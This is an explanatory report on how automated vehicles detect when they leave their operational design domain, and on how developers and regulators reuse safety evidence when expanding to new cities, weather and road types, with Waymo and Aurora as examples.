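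## How a vehicle checks that it is still inside its domain

An operational design domain restricts a vehicle on the road only if something compares it with the current operational domain. At Level 3 and above, the automated driving system has to make this comparison itself, repeatedly during a trip. It estimates the value of each attribute in the specification, compares the estimates with the limits, allowing for error, and predicts whether the car is about to cross a limit. Then it continues, restricts its driving or starts the fallback.

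### Estimating the current conditions

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) treats each estimate as a function of the attribute, the time and the location. A car can draw on several sources for each estimate.

| Source | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored map and satellite positioning | Road type, tunnels, the edge of the approved area | Wrong as soon as the road changes |
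| The car's own sensors | Rain, fog, lane markings, other road users | Short range, and bad weather can impair the sensors themselves |
| Weather service | Approaching storms, wind, temperature | Averages over a wide area, and updates may come late |
| Reports from other cars in the fleet | Ice, floods or blocked roads further ahead | Available only where another car has just driven |

Once the car has its estimates, a program can check them against a machine-readable specification, provided its rules are consistent. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied a car that parks itself after its driver gets out. They used simulated runs to refine the limits, and their software learned rules linking speed to light, fog, sun angle and rain. Two of the published rules contradict each other. Under the same light, fog and sun, one rule puts a car doing 60 km/h on a dry day inside the domain and the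 other puts it outside.

### Safety margins and the way back in

Every estimate contains some error, so a car that waits until its estimate reaches the limit will often act too late. Suppose a domain allows rain up to 7.6 mm/h and the car's rain sensor has errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm/h. (All the rain figures except the limit are invented.) At a reading of 6.5 mm/h, there is about a 14% chance that the true rate is over the limit. If the maker accepts at most a 5% chance, the car has to act at about 6.0 mm/h.

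The car also needs time to act. If it takes two minutes to reach a lay-by, and the rain is getting heavier by 0.5 mm/h each minute, the car has to head for the lay-by 1 mm/h earlier, at 5.0 mm/h. The margin is then 2.6 mm/h, and the car avoids driving in that range even though its maker designed it to drive there. A sensor with half the error would raise the threshold to 5.8 mm/h.

A monitor also needs a stricter threshold for resuming automated driving than for stopping it. If the car resumed driving itself whenever the reading fell below 5.0 mm/h, a shower that wavered between 4.8 and 5.2 would cause frequent changes. A Level 3 car would hand over and take back the driving every few minutes, and a Level 4 car would keep pulling over and setting off again. Each change carries risk, so the maker might allow driving to resume only after the reading has stayed below 3.5 mm/h for ten minutes.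 Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and a thermostat uses one to stop a boiler from constantly switching on and off.

The standards differ on what a system should do when it reaches the limit of its domain. According to Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, ISO 34503 requires the system to begin a handover or a minimal risk manoeuvre at the border. J3016 lets a system drive on briefly after a sudden change, such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, and doesn't necessarily count that as leaving the domain. A car with a margin has usually acted before this difference matters. But spray from a lorry can hide the lane markings in a second, too fast for a margin on a slowly changing reading to help.

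### Predicting an exit

Some exits are easy to predict. If a map shows a tunnel 2 km ahead and the system may not drive in tunnels, a car travelling at 130 km/h has 55 seconds. Weather and traffic call for a forecast. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) builds one from the conditions recorded so far and computes

P(G at time t + k is outside the allowed set | data up to time t),

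where G stands for the monitored conditions and k for the number of time steps ahead. If this probability passes a lower threshold, the system issues a standard warning. If it passes a higher one, the system issues a critical warning. When the car will probably exceed its limits, the system should alert the driver and give up automated driving.

If the thresholds were 10% and 50%, a 20% chance of heavy rain in five minutes would trigger a warning, giving the person in a Level 3 car time to put down a phone and look at the road before any request to intervene. But the scheme produces more warnings about rain that never arrives, and people who receive many of those may stop reacting. It also issues a warning when conditions change unexpectedly, because a forecast based on recent data is least reliable then.

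### The restricted operational domain

In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed that the specification, as well as the conditions, could change during a trip. Their restricted operational domain is the part of the operational design domain in which the car can still drive safely with the equipment that still works. In their example, as Brettin and colleagues describe it, a sensor fault shortens the car's detection range, so the car may keep driving in only some of its usual conditions.

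*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which health monitors check the equipment and report to a manager program, which works out the current restrictions. A separate monitor checks whether the car is operating within those restrictions, and a supervisor program then selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

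A stopping-distance calculation shows what a restriction might look like. Assume the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². It can stop within its detection range d if its speed v satisfies

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ d.

At 130 km/h the left side comes to about 148 m, so a car that can detect obstacles at 150 m may drive that fast. If a fault cuts the range to 80 m, the highest safe speed falls to about 93 km/h. If rain also limits braking to 3 m/s², it falls to about 74 km/h. Rain that was harmless before the fault now takes the car out of its domain unless the car slows down. A fixed specification could handle this only by requiring the car to stop as soon as the sensor failed, or by setting limits from the start that allow for a faulty sensor.

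Colwell's thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, reported a working proof of concept from the University of Waterloo. Nolte and colleagues pointed out that the 2018 design left to future work how the driving software should use the monitoring results. Without that link, a car can still be at full speed when a new, lower speed limit takes effect, triggering an emergency response when it could have slowed gradually. They argued that a car needs to adapt its ordinary driving decisions to its remaining abilities. Such decisions can take seconds, so they thought it might also need a separate backup that responds to critical faults much faster.

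Researchers have since extended the idea. Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing a domain into many small ones, called micro-ODDs, each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower and more careful driving on ice. Others have applied both ideas to remotely driven trains. Ferreira and Fallahi cite work from 2024 that links domain monitoring to degraded driving, so that a car starts to restrict its driving as it approaches a boundary.

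Brettin and colleagues apply a similar restriction to remote driving. Suppose a robotaxi reaches roadworks outside its domain and a remote driver takes it through. If the connection drops halfway, the remote driver can't stop the car, and the automated system may be unable to stop it safely because it was not designed for roadworks. They propose allowing remote driving only where the car has a system built to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. The check is then whether the car could stop safely at its current location without help, however good the mobile signal is.

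### Named conditions and unfamiliar inputs

The checks described so far compare named conditions with written limits. Engineers can inspect these rules one by one, and regulators can read them. But the checks miss anything not listed in the specification, such as the firework in San Francisco.

An out-of-distribution detector learns what the training data looked like and raises an alarm when a new input differs too much from it. It can detect a scene that nobody anticipated, such as fireworks, if the image is unusual enough, but the alarm may not indicate what is wrong.

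A monitor that checks written rules and one that detects unfamiliar inputs catch different problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained model only approximates its domain, which leaves parts of the domain badly covered. An unusual bridge on an approved motorway may look unfamiliar even though the written rules allow the car to drive there. If the maker has approved only motorways, a country lane may still look just like the lanes in the training data, and then only the written rule will stop the car.

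A learned detector also has to be reliable, including in conditions where the driving software isn't. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their method because each would need its own training and safety evidence, and therefore another operational design domain. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) recommends giving the component that estimates a model's uncertainty a wider domain than the model itself, with extra tests in the zone between the two. This can work for heavier rain or darker nights, which testers can reproduce, but not for events nobody has imagined, because testers can't check whether the detector is reliable in them.

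### Three monitors on a landing approach

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) puts these methods into one framework and adds a third kind of monitor. An operational design domain monitor checks stated conditions. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. The third kind, an out-of-model-scope monitor, checks the model's internal state or output for signs of a mistake. It is useful because a model can fail on a familiar image and succeed on an unfamiliar one.

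One study tested three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during aircraft landings. The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with an allowed approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor checked four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, against the range in the training images. The third monitor compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training, and the network made an error on about 20.2% of the images.

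| Monitor | Errors caught, of 202 | Correct results rejected, of 798 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 46 | 159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 150 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 311 |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, which supports using them together. Together they still missed about half of the errors, and the network had been right about roughly three of every four images they rejected. Dario and colleagues concluded that a system with these monitors would not be available often enough for safety-critical use. Their monitors were deliberately simple, and a car tracks objects over many images, so the rates don't apply to driving.

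In the second experiment, the written domain required clear daylight without fog, but the domain monitor could not check that condition because the image data contained no weather information. When the team added severe artificial fog, the network failed on 293 of every 1,000 images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught 281 of those failures but also rejected 666 images that the network had handled correctly. Rejecting nearly everything in severe fog is arguably right, since fog is outside the domain. With medium frosted blur, the same monitor caught only 60 of about 386 failures.

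### Reading the domain with vision-language models

Building a separate detector for every attribute is slow, and the list of attributes keeps growing. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general vision-language models, which take images and text together, could recognise the attributes without being trained for the task. They collected 2,320 images, mostly of daytime scenes, with ten for each of 232 concepts covering road markings, signs, scenery, weather, and conditions such as hard-to-read signs. They left out pedestrians and vehicles because specialised detectors already handle them well.

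Accuracy depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the right concept in 40% of images when it was given one long list of concepts. Splitting the job among five expert roles, such as a sign expert and a weather expert, raised this to 59%, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 73%. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered the score to 36%.

| Model | Overall recall | Recall on weather |
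|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Recall is the share of images in which the model named the labelled concept. Llama's lead on weather is thin, since five percentage points is only six of the 120 weather images. The team also developed its instructions on the same images it used for the comparison, which may have inflated the scores. The team could not measure false alarms with this dataset, because each image had a label for only one concept even if it showed several.

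A separate test on Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street images with broader categories, did count false alarms. Gemini found 98% of the labelled objects, but only 71% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 82% of its detections were correct. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false detection can make a car stop needlessly in dense traffic. They judged a recall of 0.73 too low for a model to act alone as a car's domain sensor. Their best instructions also used more than 24,000 tokens (units of text) per image, which is a lot of processing for a car that needs frequent updates.

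They see more use for the models offline, for example in checking a route before a company approves it, with people reviewing the results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score better. But using one in a car would still require evidence from night, snow and heavy rain, which these mostly daytime images do not provide.

### Missed exits and false alarms

A hypothetical fleet that drives 100,000 hours a week and leaves its domain once every 100 hours would have 1,000 domain exits a week. A monitor that catches 99% of them would miss 10. If it also raised one false alarm every 500 hours, it would cause 200 needless interruptions a week.

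Suppose the maker set the monitor to react sooner, and this raised the catch rate to 99.9% but produced a false alarm every 50 hours.

| Setting | Exits caught | Exits missed | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 990 | 10 | 200 |
| More sensitive | 999 | 1 | 2,000 |

The new setting prevents nine missed exits but causes 1,800 more interruptions, so it is worth using only if a missed exit does more than 200 times as much harm as an interruption. That ratio varies with the circumstances. Failing to detect the start of light rain may do no harm, but failing to detect ice on a bridge could kill someone. A needless stop in a lay-by delays the journey by a few minutes, while one in a motorway lane could cause a collision.

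Alarms are also less trustworthy where exits are rare. In the original fleet, 990 of 1,190 alarms are genuine. If the same fleet operated in a mild, quiet town with one exit per 10,000 hours, it would meet only 10 exits a week but still raise 200 false alarms, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. Monitoring more attributes has a similar effect. Ten checks that each raise one false alarm per 5,000 hours will together raise about one per 500 hours, if they rarely go off at the same time.

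The ten missed exits are also unlikely to be spread evenly across conditions. Cars in a fleet normally share software and sensors, so if one car fails to detect a thin layer of ice, the next car on the same bridge probably will too. A monitor that catches 99% of exits on average could therefore catch nearly every exit into fog but miss almost every exit onto ice.

### Conditions the system doesn't recognise

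In every case so far, the car could at least in principle detect the problem. The hardest case is when the car leaves its domain without detecting that it has. The system then keeps driving at normal speed in conditions it was not designed for, and nothing triggers a request to intervene or a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A vehicle can fail to notice that it has left its domain even if the domain is well specified. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated lorry whose domain covers motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. To show that the lorry is safe when it leaves its domain, the maker has to support three claims: the lorry correctly measures attributes such as snowfall, it recognises when the measurements amount to an exit, and an exit triggers the required manoeuvre. If the lorry mistakes heavy snow for light snow,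 it will keep driving even if the other two steps work perfectly.

A condition that makes driving unsafe can also make it harder for the vehicle to detect that condition. Snow on a camera lens, for example, can make the vehicle worse at detecting both cars and snowfall. A monitor that uses the same camera as the driving software is likely to fail along with it, so the vehicle needs independent evidence. A radar that detects a vehicle the camera misses, wheels that slip more than expected, or a weather station reporting heavy snow nearby could each reveal the problem. These checks may not help with a condition that affects no other sensor. Automated systems can also mishandle hazards familiar to any human driver, such as floodwater and construction zones, both of which have led to recalls of robotaxi software.

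Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the lorry fails to detect heavy snowfall after it goes into service. If the rate is too high, the maker can change the sensors or narrow the domain, for example by keeping the lorry off the road whenever heavy snow is forecast. This rule does not depend on the lorry detecting snow, but it also cancels trips when the forecast snow doesn't fall.

But the lorry cannot count the exits it fails to detect, so someone has to compare its records with another source, such as weather stations or people reviewing the recorded images. If reviewers find 300 exits into heavy snow and the lorry detected all of them, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such exits, because a lorry that missed 1% would detect all 300 only about one time in twenty. A fleet might need several winters to record 300 exits, and the count would leave out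 any snowfall that both the lorry and the reviewers overlooked.

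## Widening the domain and carrying safety evidence to new places

A manufacturer that wants to add a city, road type, weather condition or time of day to its domain has to show that the system drives safely under the new conditions, usually with much less experience of them than of the old ones. Some of the old evidence still counts, but how much depends on how similar the conditions are and how often the vehicle will meet conditions it has never driven in.

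### From mapping to public rides

Developers follow much the same sequence whatever they are adding. They first identify the conditions that the current domain does not cover, such as a new city's road layouts, signals, weather and traffic. Staff then drive the vehicles by hand to map the streets and record sensor data. Engineers replay the recordings in simulation, along with invented variations, and rehearse dangerous situations on a closed course. The system then drives on public roads with a safety driver. If the results are satisfactory, the developer removes the safety driver in a small area, admits a limited number of riders, and later opens the service to everyone.

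Waymo took about a year to launch in Denver. In July 2026, ten months after arriving in the city, it was a few weeks from starting driverless rides there (Metzger, 2026, *No-mo drivers*). It began admitting riders gradually in September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reported that by November Waymo had 60 vehicles on 50 square miles (130 km²) and had told officials it would probably expand before the end of the year. The airport had let Waymo map its private roads but had not approved driving there, so the company was at different stages in different parts of the same metropolitan area.

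Other launches also start small. From March 2026, Uber customers in Las Vegas could ride in cars from Motional, a Hyundai-backed developer, with a safety driver at the wheel. In December the companies removed the driver, but only for downtown, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas (The Straits Times, *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*). Waymo opened with about 60 square miles in Nashville and about 50 in San Diego. In November it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets (UA.News, *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*). Its Bay Area service alone now covers 350 square miles (KALW, *Waymo expands service in South Bay*, 2026).

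Companies choose cities for reasons besides technical similarity. In *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (Texas Public Radio, 2026), Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the companies started in Austin because Texas had permissive rules and the city was friendly to new technology. Once they were operating under those rules, she said, it made sense to add the state's other large cities. She thought mild weather might also have helped.

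According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised in April 2026 require testing with a driver, then driverless testing, then commercial service. A car needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service. A company must also get its permit modified before making any of seven kinds of change, such as a different automation level or different days of operation, and each modification requires more mileage and paperwork.

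### Recalculating the crash rate

Like the test results in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, a fleet's crash rate depends on how often it meets each condition, so a developer has to recalculate it for each new city. Let r(s) be the system's crash rate in condition s and p_new(s) the share of driving in the new place that takes place in that condition. Then

R_new = Σ p_new(s) × r(s),

where the sum runs over all the conditions. They must not overlap, and their shares must add up to 1.

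The next table compares invented crash rates per million miles for a dry city and a wetter one that also has roadworks on its freeways.

| Condition | Crash rate | Share in old city | Share in new city | Contribution in new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry streets | 1 | 98% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Heavy rain | 3 | 2% | 9% | 0.27 |
| Freeway work zones | Unknown, r | 0% | 1% | 0.01 × r |
| Whole city | | 1.04 | | 1.17 + 0.01 × r |

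The old city's overall crash rate of 1.04 comes from 98% of miles at a rate of 1 and 2% in heavy rain at a rate of 3. The fleet meets more than four times as much heavy rain in the new city, but the developer already has a crash rate for rain and can calculate the effect before deployment. It has no rate for work zones, which make up 1% of miles in the new city, because the old city had none. If the work-zone rate is 3, the same as for heavy rain, the new city's overall rate is 1.20. If it is 50, the overall rate is 1.67, and work zones account for 30% of crashes. The old city's data are equally compatible with both work-zone rates.

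To narrow that down, the developer has to drive in work zones. If its fleet drives n million miles in some condition without a crash, the developer can be about 95% confident that the crash rate there is below 3/n per million miles. Ruling out a rate of 50 crashes per million miles therefore takes 60,000 crash-free miles in work zones. Accumulating those would take six million miles of ordinary driving around the new city, but test drivers who seek out work zones could do it much sooner. No test fleet can drive enough miles to establish the rate of rare outcomes, such as deaths, this way.

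A similar case occurred in November 2026, when three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway and the state barred the company from its freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The formula also assumes that each r(s) stays the same when the fleet moves. A heavy-rain rate measured on flat streets may be too low for steep ones. Treating rain on flat streets and rain on hills as separate conditions removes that error but splits the data, and after a few such splits most conditions have very few miles. A software update can also change every rate at once.

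### Human benchmarks that fit the place

Whether a crash rate of 1.67 is good or bad depends on the human rate it is compared with, and human drivers' rates vary a great deal from place to place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares fatal crashes in the 50 largest American urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average is about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. A robotaxi company could therefore look safe in Memphis with a record that would be poor in Boston.

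Risk also changes by the hour. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates are 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. People drive only 1.5% of their miles in those hours, so the higher rates have little effect on ordinary statistics, but taxis are busy then. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) proposed adjusting the human figures to match where and when the automated fleet drives, which is the formula above with human crash rates and the fleet's shares.

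According to *Do time of day and day of week matter*, people who drove the same mix of places and hours as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Compared with that benchmark, the fleet had 82% fewer crashes with any injury (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%) over 127 million miles in the Phoenix area, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Of the 359 injury crashes the fleet avoided, 189 would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am.

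Waymo's own staff did this work, although the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the two 2026 studies after peer review. The more basic limit is that a human benchmark measures how dangerous a place is for human drivers. They have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, yet Waymo's cars ran into trouble with construction zones on freeways. A developer that ranked the difficulty of road types by human risk would have put freeways among the easy ones.

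The good overall results also come mostly from a few cities. Waymo lists about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction. This implies that human drivers would have about one such crash every 4.7 million miles, or about two over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have roughly a one in six chance of having none over that distance, so even a record of no such crashes in Atlanta would be weak evidence of safety without the results from other cities.

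### Discounting old miles

Bayesian statistics offers a way to borrow that evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the crash rate before the new data, and updates it as miles accumulate. The danger is that the choice of prior alone can reduce the miles a test has to cover. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines this effect for a common choice, the Jeffreys prior. For a target of one crash per million miles, reaching 95% confidence takes about 1.9 million crash-free miles with the Jeffreys prior, against 3 million with a flat prior, which gives the same answer as the classical method. The paper concludes that Bayesian statistics alone doesn't justify fewer test miles, though knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes can provide a way to reduce them.

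In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao and colleagues (2020) express an assessor's knowledge of how two cities compare as φ, the probability that city B is no more dangerous for the system than city A. If φ is 1, fatality-free miles in A can also count as evidence for B. If φ is smaller, they count for less, and the assessor needs more evidence from B.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the idea to target operational domains. Like Wiesbrock, they attach probabilities to a domain, in this case to whole driving scenarios. Their example is one city in winter (A) and in summer (B). The unknown chances of failure per scenario are X_A and X_B. After n_A scenarios in winter and n_B in summer without a failure, each possible pair of values gets the weight

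(1 − X_A)^n_A × (1 − X_B)^n_B,

so high failure rates lose credibility as the scenarios add up.

The assessor needs to make only three commitments, rather than choose one full prior. In the example, these are an 80% chance that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the same for summer, and a 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter. Many priors satisfy all three, so the team calculates the confidence that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000 under each of them and reports the lowest figure.

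With 200 clean summer scenarios and none from winter, that confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, the same gain as from about 120 extra summer scenarios. The benefit levels off however many more winter scenarios the assessor adds, because they can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

This method offers a principled middle ground between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it, but its example moves from a harder season to an easier one, while widening a domain usually adds harder conditions. A φ of 0.9 would be hard to justify for a fleet going from Phoenix to an icy Denver, and with a lower value the old miles would add little. The assumption becomes more plausible if the developer excludes snow from the Denver domain at first, which is one reason to open a city without its worst conditions. The method also requires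 a record with no failures and assumes the system stays the same, although developers often update their software. The team plans to account for such changes later.

### Deciding that a system is ready

Crash comparisons are available only after a launch, so a developer must use other grounds to decide whether to begin. California's 2026 rules require a safety case, a document that explains how the system works and gives evidence that it is safe. It must cover at least 14 areas. According to Covington, the DMV evaluates the substance of the safety case and can bring in outside experts. The DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define the term.

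The same rules limit how much evidence a company can bring from elsewhere. A heavy lorry needs a million test miles before commercial driverless service, half with a driver and half without. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that up to 400,000 miles may come from other jurisdictions if the operational design domain was comparable to California's and the company supplies equivalent safety data, such as crash reports. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes a draft that applied this maximum to the 500,000 driverless miles, so at least 100,000 of them had to be driven in California. The draft also required the miles to be spread "throughout the intended operational design domain", which would stop a company from collecting them all on one easy road. Unlike the Bayesian method, the rule gives full credit to qualifying miles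 from other jurisdictions up to the limit and no credit beyond it.

Developers publish less about their own thresholds. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says that the company expands once its technology and operations pass its safety framework, but does not give the scores a system must reach. The post claims that the system that drives in foggy San Francisco can also drive in snowy Denver. Waymo could test this claim by leaving one city out of the training data, running the system there, and comparing its errors with those of a version trained on that city. A small gap would suggest that the system has learned to drive in general, while a large one would suggest that it relies on local details, such as how a particular city paints its lanes. The post reports no such test. Even a good average in the held-out city would not be conclusive, because a test of a few thousand miles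 may include no roadworks.

### California's larger area: two approvals nine months apart

On 21 November 2025 the California DMV enlarged the area where Waymo may deploy driverless cars. The old area was mainly the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles. The new one covers the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS that self-driving cars should be held to a higher standard and introduced properly before they spread.

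Waymo still could not charge for driverless rides in the added territory. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV decides whether the cars may operate on public roads, and a company must get its consent before extending the area. The commission reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they reach a person during a trip, and what happens if someone hostile is outside. A company must submit a revised plan when a change would materially affect those procedures.

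Waymo filed its revised plan on 28 January 2026, ten weeks after the DMV's decision, and the commission's staff approved it on 14 August. The two previous expansions had each taken seven to nine weeks between the two agencies' approvals. This one took almost nine months and also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai.

San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System and its taxi committee both protested, arguing that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade. The transit system also feared that stalled cars would block buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut, and wanted local governments to have a say in whether robotaxis came at all. Staff rejected both protests without deciding whether they were right. They wrote that the DMV was responsible for road safety, and that local control and competition belonged in the commission's broader rulemaking.

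The timing shows a weakness in dividing the job between two agencies. The power cut happened a month after the DMV had approved the larger area, so it could not have influenced that decision. In May the commission asked Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and communication with passengers. But the commission's staff had no authority to reconsider whether the cars would block a trolley line. The DMV can restrict or revoke a permit later, so new evidence can still have an effect, but only if the DMV acts on it.

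Colorado requires much less. City officials told a Denver council committee that state law leaves them almost no power over robotaxis. Waymo's Colorado permit classifies its cars as luxury limousines because the state's utilities commission had no application form for automated vehicles. According to Denver7, the company ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe.

Waymo served only part of the area California approved. Its San Diego service began in September with about 50 square miles, then opened to the general public on 14 October, as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced, and reached La Jolla in November. In Los Angeles, Waymo covered 210 square miles before expanding to Torrance and Manhattan Beach in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

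### Driverless lorries in Texas

Aurora Innovation, an American developer of driverless lorries, quickly widened its domain along several attributes. It began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, by day and in good weather, then added night driving, rain and new routes. By September 2026 its lorries were also running without a driver on Interstate 20 between Fort Worth and El Paso, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Autonomous trucking company Aurora looks to accelerate toward profitability*.

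Night driving is worth a lot to a haulage company because federal law limits how long a person may drive, while an automated lorry could run for up to 20 hours a day. Adding night driving also changes the exposure formula more than adding a new road does, because a fleet that moves from daytime to round-the-clock work may shift a third of its miles into darkness. Human figures for late-night crashes are only a rough guide to the effect. An automated system does not get tired or drunk, but it shares the road with people who do, and its cameras get less light at night.

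Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told CNBC that the company had put the system through 15 million tests before its release. He did not say what the tests covered or how many the system had to pass, which makes the figure less meaningful. Aurora's lorries have driven more than 3 million miles on public roads since 2021, most of them with a safety operator. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads* reports that, by the company's count, they had driven more than 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026.

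If none of those 500,000 miles had ended in a crash, Aurora could be 95% confident, by the rule of 3/n, that its crash rate was below 6 per million miles. If a tenth of the miles were in rain, the limit for rain alone would be 60 per million. Each condition a company adds needs its own count of miles, and until that count is large, the company has to rely on evidence from supervised driving and simulation as well. Keeping to a few corridors helps because the lorries repeatedly meet the same junctions and slip roads, but it also makes the miles weaker evidence about the next corridor.

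One obstacle to wider operation was an American rule that the driver of a lorry stopped on a highway shoulder must set out warning triangles, which a driverless lorry cannot do. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates road haulage, allowed Level 4 lorries to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora argued that its beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition called granting the exemption "regulatory malpractice", given how little information supported it, as Land Line reported in *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. The quality of that evidence matters because warning the traffic behind is part of what makes it safe for a lorry to reach its minimal risk condition on a dark shoulder. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026, up from 20 to 30 in the autumn.

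### Snow

Snow has taken longer. Waymo's post on winter driving describes four steps: define the conditions, build a system that can handle them, validate it, and expand the service. Defining the conditions is difficult because a light dusting, a whiteout, slush, packed snow and patches of ice affect a car differently. Waymo's software distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and bare road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heating elements and a cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

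By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Those miles are useful for training, but even 90,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 33 per million miles. Waymo also tests on closed courses, where cars can lose traction on ice without endangering anyone, and in simulation. One simulated test put the car in a rare New Orleans snowfall, which no test team could have planned to drive in.

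More than a year later the work was unfinished. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, but in late November it was still testing in winter conditions there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This suggests that its driverless domain in the city did not yet include snow. That month Waymo also began heavy-snow tests in Fairbanks, Alaska, with a specialist at the wheel. RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026) quoted a local transport planner who listed ice fog, banks of ploughed snow and markings hidden under ice among the difficulties. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reported that Waymo and Tesla are both preparing for Detroit. Tesla uses only cameras there, while Waymo combines them with radar and lidar, so their limits in snow may differ.

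### Conditions missing from the old data

Critics object that new places bring situations nobody listed. The developer can reweight the rates it has and discount earlier miles, but neither helps with a condition it did not know to measure. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo's cars spread across 15 American cities, they keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle.

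Flooding is the clearest case, because rain was already in the data but standing water turned out to be a separate problem. In May 2026, floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio, a few months after the service reached the city. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated the software, but another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and in November cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggested this might mean the problem is harder than it looks.

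Waymo replies that it builds one system for all places, so that what the cars learn in one city is available in the next, and that each car measures the weather for the rest of its local fleet. It can also suspend service, as it did in the Bay Area before the November storms, writing that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". As the company grew, crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but it reports fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023.

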